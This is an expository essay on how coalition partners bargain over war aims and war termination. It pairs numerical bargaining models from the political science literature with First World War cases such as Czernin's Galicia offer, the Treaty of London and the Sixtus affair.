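# How coalition partners bargain over war aims and over when to stop fighting

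## How wars end by bargaining, and what changes when one side is a coalition

A coalition consists of two or more parties fighting a common enemy. Before its members can stop fighting, they have to reach terms with that enemy and agree among themselves on what to demand and how to divide the spoils, meaning the territory, money or influence that winners take. Political scientists have a fairly well developed theory of bargaining with the enemy, but mainly for wars with one state on each side. The obstacles it identifies also arise between coalition partners, so that theory is the natural place to start.

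Coalition wars are common and include both world wars. About 40% of interstate wars in the past two centuries were multilateral, according to Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, which takes the figure from the Correlates of War project's catalogue of wars. Since 1945, coalitions have formed on at least one side in only about a quarter of international crises, but the United States assembled one for nearly half of its uses of force after 1948 and for almost all of them after the Cold War.

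A coalition is a group of states that act together in a given crisis, with or without a treaty. This distinguishes it from an alliance, which is a treaty promising future conduct that a government may not keep when war comes. The United States secured Turkey's cooperation against Iraq in 1991 but failed to in 2003, although both countries belonged to NATO throughout. Wolford dates a coalition from the moment its members jointly threaten force, so his data include some that never had to fight.

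### War as failed bargaining

Scholars used to explain a war by what the winner stood to gain from it. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) recounts how, since the mid-1990s, they have instead asked why two governments in a dispute did not agree to the likely result of a war and avoid the losses of fighting it.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better for both than a fight, because a deal saves the $40 that they would together lose by fighting.

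The $30 in Fearon's example is each player's war value. A party's war value is what it expects to get from fighting on, minus its own costs, and it will accept no settlement worth less. War value differs from war aims, which are what a party wants from the settlement. A government that aims for the whole stake may still sensibly accept a third of it.

The same arithmetic works with three parties. Suppose partners A and B are fighting an enemy, D, over a stake worth 100. If they fight to the end, the coalition wins the whole stake with probability 0.6 and D keeps it with probability 0.4. A and B would split their winnings equally. Whoever wins, A and B would each lose 5 by fighting on, and D would lose 10.

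| Party | Expected share if the war goes on | Cost of fighting on | War value | Share under one possible peace | Gain from that peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The war values add up to 80 and the stake is worth 100. The three would lose the difference of 20 by fighting on, and it is all they have to bargain over. A general peace, one that ends the war for all the partners together, could give A 30, B 30 and D 40, and each would be better off than at war. Many other divisions would also leave all three better off. All such divisions make up the settlement range, the set of agreements that every party whose consent is needed prefers to fighting on.

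If A and B acted as a single state, the range for their joint share would be 50 to 70. Fearon's general formula gives the same range, from *p* − *c*(coalition) to *p* + *c*(D), where *p* is the coalition's chance of winning and *c* is each side's costs as a fraction of the stake. Here, that is 0.6 − 0.1 to 0.6 + 0.1. Fearon shows that such a range always exists under three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, even if the parties disagree about it; leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the stake divides smoothly.

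### Why the parties fight on

If a better deal always exists, something must keep the parties from reaching it. Fearon's first candidate explanation is that governments have private information and a motive to lie about it. Each knows more than its enemy does about its own weapons, plans and willingness to suffer, and each gains by appearing stronger than it is. Disclosure often doesn't help because, as Lake and Wan point out, a state that reveals its battle plans to prove its strength loses the advantage the plans gave it. Suppose that A and B believe their chance of winning is 0.9, while D still puts it at 0.6. The partners' war values rise to 40 each and D's stays at 30. The total of 110 exceeds the whole stake, so no division can satisfy all three.

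The second candidate is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone would accept fails because someone will later have reason to break it. Suppose D would use a truce to rearm, so that the coalition would have only a 0.2 probability of winning a second war soon afterwards. D's war value would then be 70 (80 less its cost of 10), and D could insist on at least that much. A and B would be left with at most 30 between them, compared with the 50 they expect from fighting now. If the truce is so short that it brings them little benefit, they will turn down a peace of 30, 30 and 40. All three would prefer that peace to war if it could last, and D would promise to honour it, but nobody can enforce the promise.

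Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the general condition. Leaving aside discounting of future benefits, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, D's war value jumps by 40, from 30 to 70, while peace saves only 20. If D rearmed slowly enough, the parties could avoid war by adjusting the terms a little at a time.

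Fearon's third possible explanation for war is that the parties cannot divide the stakes, and he finds it the least convincing. Only one prince could sit on the throne of Spain, the issue that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. But most disputes have several parts, and governments can trade one against another or pay each other in money. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. If the stake of 100 is a single fortress, the parties could draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance for the coalition and 0.4 for D. This would give everyone the same odds as war without the losses. But the loser of the draw can refuse to hand over the fortress and fight after all, which is again a commitment problem.

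Scholars still dispute which of the remaining two matters more, and the answer seems to depend on how long a war has lasted. Powell doubts that ignorance can sustain a long war. He cites Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, both sides of an insurgency usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and resolve, yet keep fighting. Long wars between states are the exception. The 78 wars between states that scholars counted from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and 13 of them lasted three years or more. Ignorance could account for many of the short ones.

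Powell also points to cases where better information brought war closer. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war once it concluded that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Powell accepts that German doubts about British resolve may have contributed to the outbreak of war in 1939, but he thinks they poorly explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940.

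### How fighting leads to a settlement

When the parties cannot settle because they lack information, fighting supplies evidence that talks could not. Slantchev (2004), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war in which the parties bargain and fight at the same time and learn from both. Unlike offers, which negotiators can shade to look tougher than they are, battle results cannot be faked. In the running example, a failed offensive might lower the partners' estimate of their chances from 0.9 to 0.7. Each partner's war value would then fall from 40 to 30, so the three war values would total 90 and a settlement would be possible.

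Learning can also get in the way of a deal. Fearon (2021) observes that a buyer who discovers he has paid too much for a bad car usually has to live with it, whereas a state that regrets a settlement can go back to war. If D accepts an offer eagerly, A and B may conclude that D was weaker than they thought and demand more. D can foresee this, so it has a reason to refuse even a fair offer. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, models this problem for a government that faces rebels and cannot commit to maintaining its offer once they have shown weakness by accepting it. He wanted to explain why virtually all wars include long stretches of fighting in which nobody makes a serious offer, a pattern that does not fit well with an account of war as continuous bargaining.

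When distrust prevents a deal, fighting can help by leaving the enemy unable to break one. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2010) argues that mounting losses and fading hopes push a government towards peace only if it trusts the enemy to keep the peace afterwards. A government without that trust may pursue total victory despite its losses, because it could then annex the enemy, occupy it or replace its rulers. In the running example, a coalition that has occupied D no longer has to worry that D will rearm.

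Reiter counts about a quarter of the wars between 1815 and 1992 as ending with the loser annexed or under a government that the victor had imposed. In a review of Reiter's book, Slantchev asks why most wars stop short of total victory if only total victory reliably cures distrust. Reiter answers that a government may despair of winning or expect the costs of fighting to soar, that it may capture ground which makes a new attack harder, or that an outside power may guarantee the settlement. Slantchev agrees that each of these could reasonably help bring peace, but does not see why the parties must fight to obtain them, since they could hand over the strategic ground or call in the guarantor without a war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) had found much the same gap in the existing versions of the commitment argument, which explains why distrustful states start fighting better than it explains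 why they stop before total victory.

War may not strictly require either obstacle. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) presents a model in which war can occur even though neither side has private information, fighting brings only costs, and peace is the best outcome for both. Each side keeps fighting for a time because whichever first deviates from the pattern of fighting would get the worst settlement it could be made to accept. Losing the ability to hurt the enemy becomes a major reason to stop. Powell thinks such models explain war weakly at best without a good account of why the parties would miss the peaceful outcomes, also present in the models, that both prefer.

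All these models assume that leaders reason about costs and chances in a fairly orderly way. Lake and Wan regard doubts about that assumption as the main challenge to the approach. One common reply keeps the assumption but separates leaders' interests from their country's, since a war that is bad for a country may be good for the people who decide whether to continue it.

Most wars end in a negotiated settlement. Strachan (2026) argues in *How Do Wars End?* that this is true even of wars that lead to unconditional surrender, because the defeated still hope to save something by signing and the victors expect to gain more from a settlement than from further fighting.

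### What a coalition adds

Other people may prevent leaders who want to end a war from doing so. Elizabeth Stanley's book on the subject lists this among the obstacles to peace and includes both domestic and foreign actors. A coalition partner is the foreign actor best placed to block peace.

In the running example, suppose D offers to give up 60. That is within the range of 50 to 70, so the war would end if A and B were one state. But suppose A claims 40 of the 60 and leaves B with 20. B's war value is 25, so B would rather fight on, and the peace fails over a division that doesn't matter to D. A can rescue it with a side payment, which is something one partner gives another to win its consent. B would accept anything above 5, and A would still prefer peace to war if it gave less than 15.

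The less the enemy concedes, the more closely the partners must agree on how to divide the concessions. If D gives up 70, A's share can be anywhere from 25 to 45 and both partners will still do at least as well as at war. If D gives up 60, A's share must be between 25 and 35, and if D gives up only 52, it must be between 25 and 27.

Adding a partner leaves the surplus at 20, and if A and B can shift shares freely between them, every total from 50 to 70 remains workable. A settlement becomes harder to reach when the obstacles that divide enemies also divide partners. B may pretend that it needs 40 when it would settle for 26. A may promise to compensate B after the war, but B may doubt that A will do so once it no longer needs B's army. Or the spoils may include a port that both want and only one can hold.

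Wolford's research gives reason to expect such disputes. Partners value the stakes differently, will bear different amounts of risk, and never share the costs of a war evenly. Even on the Western Front in the First World War, Britain and France clashed over how to divide effort, territory and casualties. States therefore want compensation for joining, which may be money, a say over the spoils, or changes to military and bargaining strategy. Partners usually start bargaining with each other well before anyone talks to the enemy, and the terms they agree on may limit what the coalition can later offer.

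A second partner also adds another party that must consent to peace. In the example of the failed offensive, suppose that A now puts the chance of victory at 0.6 while B still puts it at 0.9. Their war values are 25 and 40, and D's is 30, so the total of 95 leaves a little room for peace. But an equal division no longer works, because even if D gave up the full 70, B would refuse its half of 35. Peace now requires A, whose view of the battlefield is more sober, to accept less than B. If A had the authority to sign for both, B's war value would no longer matter and an equal split would pass. The outcome can therefore depend on whose consent is required, which coalitions often leave unsettled.

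Finally, a member can leave. A's war value is 25 only if B keeps fighting. If B makes a separate peace, a settlement with the enemy that leaves its partners at war, A is less likely to win and its costs probably rise, while D's prospects improve. The numbers in the table are therefore less firm than in a war between two states, because each partner's war value depends on what it expects the other to do. The mere possibility that B will leave can gain it a larger share, since A will give up something to keep it in the war.

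## How partners with different aims arrive at one set of terms

Partners that want different things from victory can find it easier to share than partners that want the same thing. In the example so far, A and B each wanted as much of the stake as possible, so whatever one received, the other lost. Suppose instead that the stake is two provinces, X and Y, each worth 50 to the enemy, D. A wants only X and B wants only Y. If the coalition wins, each partner takes the province it wants, so the war values are still 25 for A, 25 for B and 30 for D.

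If D can split both provinces, the three can reach the same peace as before. D gives up 60% of each, which leaves A with 30, B with 30 and D with 40. The partners have no shared gain to divide, but they still compete because D will give up no more than 70 in all. If A demands more of X, less of Y remains for B.

### Provinces that nobody can split

Now suppose that D can hand over a province only as a whole. It then has four choices.

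| What D gives up | A gets | B gets | D keeps | Who would rather fight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | A and B |
| X only | 50 | 0 | 50 | B |
| Y only | 0 | 50 | 50 | A |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 0 | D |
| War value | 25 | 25 | 30 | |

Each choice leaves someone worse off than at war, so the war continues unless there is some further exchange. The partners' different aims caused no problem while the provinces could be split, but they matter now because B has no use for X.

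Money can restore the peace. If D gives up X and pays B 10, and A makes a side payment of 20 to B, then A ends with 30, B with 30 and D with 40, as if they had split the provinces. The enemy may have to contribute because B needs at least 25. A can afford that much, but would then gain nothing from peace. D cannot satisfy B alone either, since it would rather fight than pay more than 20. Together A and D can afford 45, which exceeds what B needs by 20, the amount that the three save by not fighting.

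Partners can also compensate each other with concessions on unrelated issues. Suppose A owns an island that it values at 10 and B values at 30. If D gives up X and A gives B the island, A ends with 40, B with 30 and D with 50. A and D do better than under the cash settlement and B does no worse, because the island is worth more to B than to A. Linking issues this way works best when partners value things differently, so divergent aims can make a settlement easier to reach as well as harder.

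### Whose consent, and whose promise

The table assumes that both partners must agree. If A alone could sign for the coalition, D could end the war by giving up X and paying nobody. Compared with fighting on, A would gain 25, D would gain 20 and B would lose 25.

A unanimity rule protects B from this outcome and gives it leverage. A and D would both rather pay B than fight, so B could in principle hold out for as much as 45, which would leave the other two barely better off than at war. B may therefore gain more from its veto than from its army. The danger is that B asks for too much, or that A and D each wait for the other to pay.

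Giving A the sole decision removes B's veto without adding another, so it can only widen the set of settlements available. But it does not help bring peace when A is the partner that wants to continue fighting. It also works only if B complies, and compliance later became a problem between the United States and its weaker partners in Korea and Vietnam.

Even when everyone has agreed on a price, B must believe that A will pay it. Suppose D pays its 10 at once and A promises to pay its 20 after the war. B needs an expected 15 from A to reach its war value of 25, so it will accept only if it thinks A is at least 75% likely to keep its word. If A pays in advance instead, A must trust B. Once B has A's 20, peace offers it only another 10, against 25 from fighting on, so it does better to keep the money and refuse to sign. Unless the partners exchange payment and signature at the same moment, or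 have an outsider hold the money, they face a commitment problem with each other, whether or not they trust D.

### A third actor with a choice of wars

In all these cases a suitable payment would make peace possible. Gallop (2016) argues in *More dangerous than dyads* that adding a third actor can make war unavoidable even when everyone is fully informed and every agreement is perfectly enforceable. That would be an exception to Fearon's finding that some settlement is always better than war for both sides.

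Gallop's three states disagree about a single policy, which the model represents as a point on a line. Each state has a preferred point, a level of military strength and a cost of going to war, and each loses more the further the policy ends up from its preferred point. Gallop biases the model towards peace by having the proposed policy come, in effect, from a mediator who only wants to avoid war. Each state then accepts the proposal or attacks one of the others. If only two are fighting, the third can join or stay out. A state's chance of winning is its share of the total strength of those fighting, and the winner sets the policy at its own preferred point. The states cannot pay each other.

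One of Gallop's numerical examples shows how peace can fail. On a scale of 0 to 100, state P wants a policy of 0, Q wants 10 and R wants 100. Q is three times as strong as P or R, but a war would reduce Q's payoff by 50 and P's or R's by only 10.

R can attack P, knowing that Q would lose more than it gained by joining. P and R are equally strong, so the policy would be equally likely to end up at 0 or 100. On average R would end up 50 away from what it wants and lose another 10 from fighting, so it will reject any policy below 40. P's best alternative is to attack Q, and R would then join the war. The average policy after that three-way war is 26, and P would also lose 10 from fighting, so it will reject any policy above 36. No policy is acceptable to both P and R, so the three fight.

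Fearon's argument does not rule this out, because P and R are comparing peace with different wars. If a three-way war were the only alternative, all three would prefer a policy of 26. R turns down 26 because it would rather fight P alone. In the running example, by contrast, the war values of A, B and D all come from the same war, so they cannot add up to more than the stake as long as the three agree on the odds.

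Gallop compares the result to a stake that has become indivisible, since any policy that satisfies two of the states is worse than war for the third. Payments would help here, as they would with the two provinces. If the three settled on a policy of 10, R would be 90 away from its goal and would need at least 30 in compensation. P could afford to pay up to 26. Q would get exactly the policy it wanted and avoid a loss of at least 50 from any of the possible wars, so it could easily cover the rest.

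Gallop calculated the outcome for 6,888,000 combinations of preferences, strengths and costs, and found war in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%. That share depends on the range of values Gallop chose to test, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes lead to war. War was generally more common when the states' preferences were further apart and less common when their strengths were more unequal.

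In historical data that Gallop cites, 15% of militarised disputes with more than two participants escalated to war, compared with 2% of disputes between two states. This fits the model, but the gap could also exist because the most dangerous disputes draw in more countries. Wolford also finds that crises escalate more often when coalitions take part than when states act alone, and that coalitions' greater military power does not fully explain the difference.

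The model applies only loosely to two partners on the same side, because it concerns how wars start and, in its basic version, each state fights for itself. P even attacks Q, the state whose aims are closest to its own, because that is the only way to bring Q's strength into the war, whereas coalition partners have better ways to enlist each other.

Gallop examines a version of the model in which two states that fight together gain an extra advantage over the third state. A small advantage leaves the main results intact, but if it is large enough, the model works like bargaining between two sides, and peace is always possible. Gallop also shows that three fully informed states dividing a good among themselves, as Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland, can always find a division they all prefer to war.

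The model is therefore most relevant to coalitions whose members want the enemy to adopt different policies, since they must all accept the same result. Gallop gives Iran's nuclear programme as an example. Even then, the partners must face different wars if bargaining fails, as they would if one of them could profitably fight on alone. If they can only continue or end the same war together, they would all prefer a compromise that matches the average result of that war to fighting it.

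### Galicia for Alsace-Lorraine

In the spring of 1917, Austria-Hungary offered some of its own territory to its ally Germany to win German consent to peace. France would probably not settle unless Germany returned Alsace-Lorraine, which it had annexed in 1871, and the offer was meant to make that loss acceptable.

Its foreign minister, Count Ottokar Czernin, met the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, in Vienna on 16 March. According to minutes that the Austrian Academy of Sciences has put online, Czernin told him that the monarchy was at the end of its strength. Hunger typhus had broken out in parts of Bohemia, raw materials would last only until the autumn, and the army was about to call up its last reserves. In the running example's terms, Austria-Hungary's war value had fallen steeply, so it was willing to make concessions for peace.

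Bethmann Hollweg replied that he could not recommend to the Kaiser that Germany give up Alsace-Lorraine, nor justify doing so to the German people. He was willing, though, to discuss exchanging parts of the two provinces for Briey-Longwy, an iron-ore district in France. He therefore did not see Alsace-Lorraine as strictly indivisible, but he wanted something valuable from France for even a piece of it.

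The two men also argued about spoils. Czernin wanted the partners' gains to stay in proportion. If Germany only recovered its pre-war position, Austria-Hungary would accept the same, but if Germany gained land, Austria-Hungary must have Wallachia, the southern part of Romania. He said no government could let the monarchy gain nothing while its allies expanded. Bethmann Hollweg objected that the German public would not understand why Austria-Hungary should gain so much of Romania while Germany gained little. According to the minutes, he accepted the principle of proportion, but Czernin admitted in a marginal note that the wording was not quite what they had said.

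Czernin also had to reconcile Austria and Hungary. On 22 March, a council under Emperor Karl discussed leaving Poland to Germany and taking Romanian territory in return. The Hungarian prime minister, Count István Tisza, insisted that Wallachia go to Hungary, and offered to compensate Austria by giving up Hungary's rights in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Austrian prime minister, Count Heinrich Clam-Martinic, replied that he could not defend this bargain to the Austrian public and wanted part of northern Serbia as well. Karl postponed the question so that Czernin could at least have instructions for his talks with Germany.

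At that council, Tisza still expected Galicia, Austria's own Polish province, to remain in the monarchy. Less than two weeks later, when Karl met Kaiser Wilhelm II at Homburg on 3 April, Czernin proposed that Austria-Hungary cede Galicia to a Polish kingdom under German domination and that Germany cede all of Alsace-Lorraine to France. Stevenson (1991), in *The failure of peace by negotiation in 1917*, reports these terms and calls the scheme over-ingenious. In *Czernin, Ottokar Graf*, Rill (2014) says Austria offered Russian Poland as well as Galicia and asked Germany to give up only parts of Alsace-Lorraine. Stevenson dates the Homburg offer precisely, whereas Rill summarises proposals from the whole spring and summer, so Czernin may have varied his terms. Ten days before Homburg, Karl had secretly promised the French that he would support their claim to Alsace-Lorraine.

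Germany refused. Rill gives prestige as the reason, which agrees with what Bethmann Hollweg had said about the Kaiser and the public. The records point to several other reasons as well. Germany's leaders were more hopeful than Austria's. Bethmann Hollweg thought the upheaval in Russia and the submarine campaign against Britain might soon lead the enemy to ask for terms, in which case an early concession to France would have been wasted. A senior official who accompanied him warned that the German military expected to defeat Britain soon and would not accept moderate terms.

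Germany was in the same position as the over-hopeful B, whose war value was 40. In the two-province example, transfers of 20 and 10 would no longer get such a partner to agree, and A and D would have to hand over at least 40 of the 45 they can give up.

Germany may also have stood to gain less from the offer than Austria-Hungary stood to lose. The Austrians had already decided to leave Russian Poland to Germany in return for gains elsewhere, so the offer added only Galicia. On 23 April, three weeks after Homburg, German civilian and military leaders adopted a programme that included Briey-Longwy, large annexations from Poland, and Lithuania and Courland on the Baltic. They planned to gain in the east without giving up anything in the west.

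Accepting the bargain would not have guaranteed peace either. Bethmann Hollweg doubted that concessions could win France over, and he wanted to keep the occupied parts of France and Belgium as security for the return of Germany's colonies, most of which it had lost. Czernin was asking Germany to give up a province but could not say what Britain would do next.

It was also unclear whose consent Czernin needed. Herwig points out in *War Termination in Historical Perspective* that under the German constitution only the Kaiser could make peace, with the chancellor's countersignature, and that the chief of the general staff had no formal say. In practice, Stevenson writes, the high command under Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff had become like a sovereign body within the government. The two generals opposed any territorial sacrifice that would weaken Germany in the next war, which they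 thought inevitable. The Kaiser sympathised with military thinking and feared a confrontation with the generals. Bethmann Hollweg privately dismissed the April programme as "fantasies", but he lost his post in July after Hindenburg and Ludendorff threatened to resign. An offer that satisfied the chancellor might therefore still have failed.

After Homburg, Czernin turned from inducements to pressure. In a memorandum of 12 April, he predicted that another winter of war would bring revolution in both empires. The Kaiser thought revolution unlikely in Germany, and Bethmann Hollweg answered that giving in to the enemy was the surest way to bring the monarchies down. The agreement the partners reached in mid-May concerned the spoils. Austria-Hungary would expand mainly in Romania, where Germany would take the larger share of the oil industry, the railways and the local Danube shipping. It left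 out Western Europe, where Germany would have had to make concessions for a general peace.

Czernin repeated the Galicia offer in August, and Bethmann Hollweg's successor, Georg Michaelis, told him that Germany could make no important concession in Alsace-Lorraine. In a reply quoted in Austria-Forum's online edition of Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, Germany said it was "currently not interested" in Galicia. Czernin then withdrew the offer.

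Czernin could apply more pressure by threatening to leave the war. In July the jurist Heinrich Lammasch advised him to give Germany 48 hours to agree to cede Alsace-Lorraine, or Austria-Hungary would make peace alone. According to Austria-Forum, Czernin told the German ambassador about the suggestion and assured him that he would not follow it. In a postwar interview in Papers Past's *Whitewashing the Kaiser*, he claimed that Ludendorff had been willing to declare war on Austria-Hungary if it made a separate peace. Czernin had his own record to defend by then, but his government had other reasons to doubt that it could leave. Figures its army command compiled on 18 July suggested that the country could get through the next winter only with imports from Poland, Romania and Serbia, and German troops controlled most of those supplies.

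## Territory promised to partners, and the failed peace moves of 1916 and 1917

Germany's enemies also had trouble agreeing on terms. Britain, France and Russia, which led the opposing coalition, the Entente, had offered enemy territory to other governments in return for joining the war, and to each other in return for staying in it. Such promises are easy to make while the fighting lasts, because the land belongs to somebody else, but they make it harder to accept an enemy peace offer that gives the partners less than they were promised.

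### How a promise raises the price of peace

Suppose the partners in the running example can again divide the stake however they like, and a third state, C, is willing to join them. C's army would raise the coalition's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.7, and C would lose 3 by fighting. A and B promise C 30 of the spoils and plan to split the other 70 equally.

| Party | Share if the coalition wins | Expected share | Cost of fighting on | War value | Minimum if C must get its full 30 |
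|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 24.5 | 5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| B | 35 | 24.5 | 5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| C | 30 | 21 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 23 | 77 | 89 |

The four would now save 23 by making peace. The promise to C is worth only 21 on average, because C gets nothing if the coalition loses, and C's war value is 18. C should therefore prefer a certain 20 to fighting on for 30. But if A and B have agreed not to settle until C gets its full 30, the minimums add up to 89, which leaves only 11 to bargain over.

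The promise rules out the more moderate settlements. Without it, D could end the war by giving up anything from 57 to 80, but the promise raises the minimum to 69. If D offered 65, the partners could split it into 22 for A, 22 for B and 21 for C. All four would be better off than at war, but the promise obliges A and B to refuse.

A further promise can eliminate the remaining range of settlements. Suppose A has also agreed not to settle until B gets its full 35. B's minimum rises by 15.5, more than the 11 left in that range, so no division of the stake meets everybody's minimum. If A holds out for 35 as well, the partners have divided the entire stake among themselves in advance, and only D's total defeat can satisfy them.

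C may insist on 30 even though it would gain by accepting less. Its government may have told the public that the war is about winning 30. It may also distrust any offer to make up the shortfall later.

A and B each had a war value of 25 before C joined and have only 19.5 afterwards. They gain from the deal only if their chance of winning without C would be below 0.49, as it might be if C were about to join D instead. The same threshold applies if C later threatens to leave. If A and B would still have a better than 0.49 chance of winning without C, they are better off letting it go and keeping its share.

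### What the Entente promised

Italy was in C's position in 1915. It had been an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but 1914-1918-online's *London, Treaty of (1915)* (2019) recounts that it declared neutrality at the outbreak of war. Both sides then offered it territory. Germany wanted to offer Italy the Trentino, an Austrian region with an Italian-speaking population, and Austria-Hungary agreed in March 1915. According to *Allies sign Treaty of London*, Austrian defeats against Russia encouraged the Italians to ask for more. The Entente could easily offer more than Austria-Hungary, because most of the land it was offering belonged to Austria-Hungary.

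In the *Treaty of London*, signed on 26 April 1915, Italy promised to use all its resources against all the Entente's enemies. In return it would get the Trentino, the rest of Tyrol south of the Alpine watershed, Trieste, Gorizia, Istria, Dalmatia and the Albanian port of Valona. Britain, France and Russia had pledged to each other in September 1914 not to make a separate peace. Italy joined them in a similar pledge on the day it signed the treaty, as UK Parliament's *Declaration between Great Britain, France, Italy and Russia* confirms. Italy therefore had a list of promised territories and a claim to be consulted before any of its allies accepted a peace that gave it less.

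Britain, France and Russia even promised to support Italy in preventing the pope from taking any diplomatic steps towards peace, according to a clause quoted in Dickinson (1919), *Documents and Statements Relating to Peace Proposals & War Aims*. Dickinson writes that only Britain, France and Italy failed to respond when Benedict XV proposed terms in August 1917, and he presumes that this clause was the reason.

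Britain and France used a promise of territory to keep Russia, which was already fighting, in the war. In March and April 1915 they agreed that after victory Russia could annex Constantinople and the Straits, the passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, provided that Britain and France achieved their own aims in the Ottoman Empire and elsewhere. In 1916 the two agreed with each other, and then with Russia, on how to divide much of the rest of that empire. These bargains depended on one another, so a partner that offered the Ottomans an easy peace would have upset several of them.

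Romania entered the war in August 1916 after the Entente promised it Transylvania, the Banat and most of Bukovina, all in Austria-Hungary. By December the Central Powers, the coalition led by Germany and Austria-Hungary, had overrun most of the country. Romania could now do much less to win the land, but the promise still stood.

The promises also set partners against each other. Most people in Dalmatia were Slavs, and Serbia had its own hopes there. In *Genesis of the Secret Treaty of London* (1919), Gordon-Smith, an officer in the Serbian army, considered the treaty the greatest threat to good relations among the Allies after the war.

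### The notes of December 1916

On 12 December 1916, Germany and its three allies proposed peace talks. In its note, which Dickinson reprints, Germany boasted of their "indestructible strength" and claimed that they did not want to crush their enemies, but named no terms. Six days later, US President Woodrow Wilson asked both sides to state their terms. He pointed out that the aims both sides had declared were, in general outline, virtually the same. Germany replied that delegates should meet at once in a neutral place, and again gave no terms.

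Ten Allied governments jointly rejected the German proposal on 30 December. They began by recalling their pledge to stop fighting only together. They called the offer a manoeuvre meant to divide opinion in their countries and to impose a peace based on the territory each side then held, when Germany occupied Belgium, Poland and part of France.

The Allies' reply to Wilson on 10 January 1917 was more specific. Egedy (2014), in *Lloyd George and the Dual Monarchy, 1917–1918*, quotes its demand to liberate Italians, Slavs, Romanians and "Czecho-Slovaks" from foreign rule. The Allies also wanted to remove the Ottoman Empire from Europe. They were now publicly calling for much of what they had secretly promised Italy, Romania and Russia. Dickinson thought these demands plainly unattainable without a crushing victory.

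The promises help explain the January terms better than they explain the December refusal. Germany had not yet said what it wanted, so nobody knew whether Italy or Russia would have to give anything up, and the Allies could have asked Germany for its terms before refusing.

One reason for not asking was the risk to the coalition. Law & Liberty's *Remembering World War I* sets out the reasoning of Sir Edward Grey, British foreign secretary until that December. Britain needed at least to weaken Germany substantially, and it could not win without its allies. The allies could get more tolerable terms without defeating Germany than Britain could, so Grey concluded that Britain needed them more than they needed Britain. He also concluded that even discussing war aims in public was dangerous. If talks began, any partner might wonder whether another was about to trade away its share, and decide to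 make its own arrangements first.

### Emperor Karl's offer and the Italian claims

Karl's secret approach to France in 1917 tested the promise to Italy more directly. Two brothers of his wife, Empress Zita, Princes Sixtus and Xavier of Bourbon-Parma, were officers in the Belgian army. 1914-1918-online's *Sixtus Affair* (2014) dates the first contact to 29 January, when the princes met their mother in Switzerland. They understood the Entente's minimum terms to be Alsace-Lorraine for France, the restoration of Belgium and Serbia, and Constantinople for Russia. These terms included nothing for Italy, an omission that Austria-Forum calls strange.

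Karl gave Sixtus a letter on 24 March. In it, according to Frank's *'C'est la paix!'*, he supported France's claim to Alsace-Lorraine and said Belgium should recover its independence and its colonies. Serbia would recover its sovereignty and gain an outlet to the Adriatic, provided it suppressed societies that aimed to destroy the monarchy. When the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, heard of the letter, he exclaimed that it meant peace.

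The letter did not mention Italy either. According to Egedy, Lloyd George later remarked sarcastically that Karl was very ready to give up Germany's conquests since 1870 but would surrender nothing of his own to the Italians.

The French premier, Alexandre Ribot, showed Lloyd George the letter in April under a pledge of secrecy. Lloyd George wanted to tell the Italians, but Sixtus refused because he expected them to obstruct the talks and feared they might inform Germany. When the two premiers met Italy's foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, at Saint-Jean-de-Maurienne in the French Alps on 19 April, they therefore had to ask about peace with Austria-Hungary as if responding to rumours.

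Lloyd George offered Italy territory in Turkey as a side payment, and warned that if Austria-Hungary made peace with Russia instead, Austria-Hungary could turn far larger forces against Italy. Sonnino would not lower his demands. By Egedy's account, Sonnino said it would be very hard to persuade Italians to keep fighting if their chief enemy obtained peace without conceding everything. According to Austria-Forum, he also predicted a revolution.

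Sonnino had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but he also had reason to insist on the treaty while Italy's army was still useful. After the victory Italy received the Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste and Istria, but its partners refused it Dalmatia. *Primary Documents*, an online collection of texts from the war, notes that Italian nationalists then complained that Italy had been robbed. A promise of compensation in 1917 might not have been fully kept either.

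In May, Karl's envoy said that Italy had secretly offered to settle for the Italian-speaking part of Tyrol. Karl repeated the claim in a second letter, dated 9 May, and showed some willingness to give up this territory. Historians have not established whether anyone in Italy made the offer. Egedy cites one who suspects that Karl was clumsily trying to deceive the Entente, while Zita later attributed the offer to the commander of the Italian army.

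His foreign minister, Czernin, was less willing. He attached a note that ruled out any one-sided cession and said Austria-Hungary would discuss giving up land only in exchange for other land. Lloyd George asked Sixtus whether Italy's African colonies of Eritrea and Somaliland would do, and the prince dismissed the idea as nonsense from Austria's point of view. Even if the exchange had been acceptable, it would have met only a small part of Italy's claims under the Treaty of London. Lloyd George thought those claims exaggerated and wanted Karl to concede "something" to Italy, but not everything it claimed.

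France also had objections. Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, told Sixtus that his success would not really help France. Lloyd George believed the French feared a peace that benefited only Austria-Hungary and Italy, because Italy would then leave the war. He reckoned that detaching Austria-Hungary would make up for losing Italy ten times over. The two governments faced the same calculation as A and B when C might leave, and reached opposite answers. France could reasonably weigh the risk differently, since it would still have had a German army on its soil.

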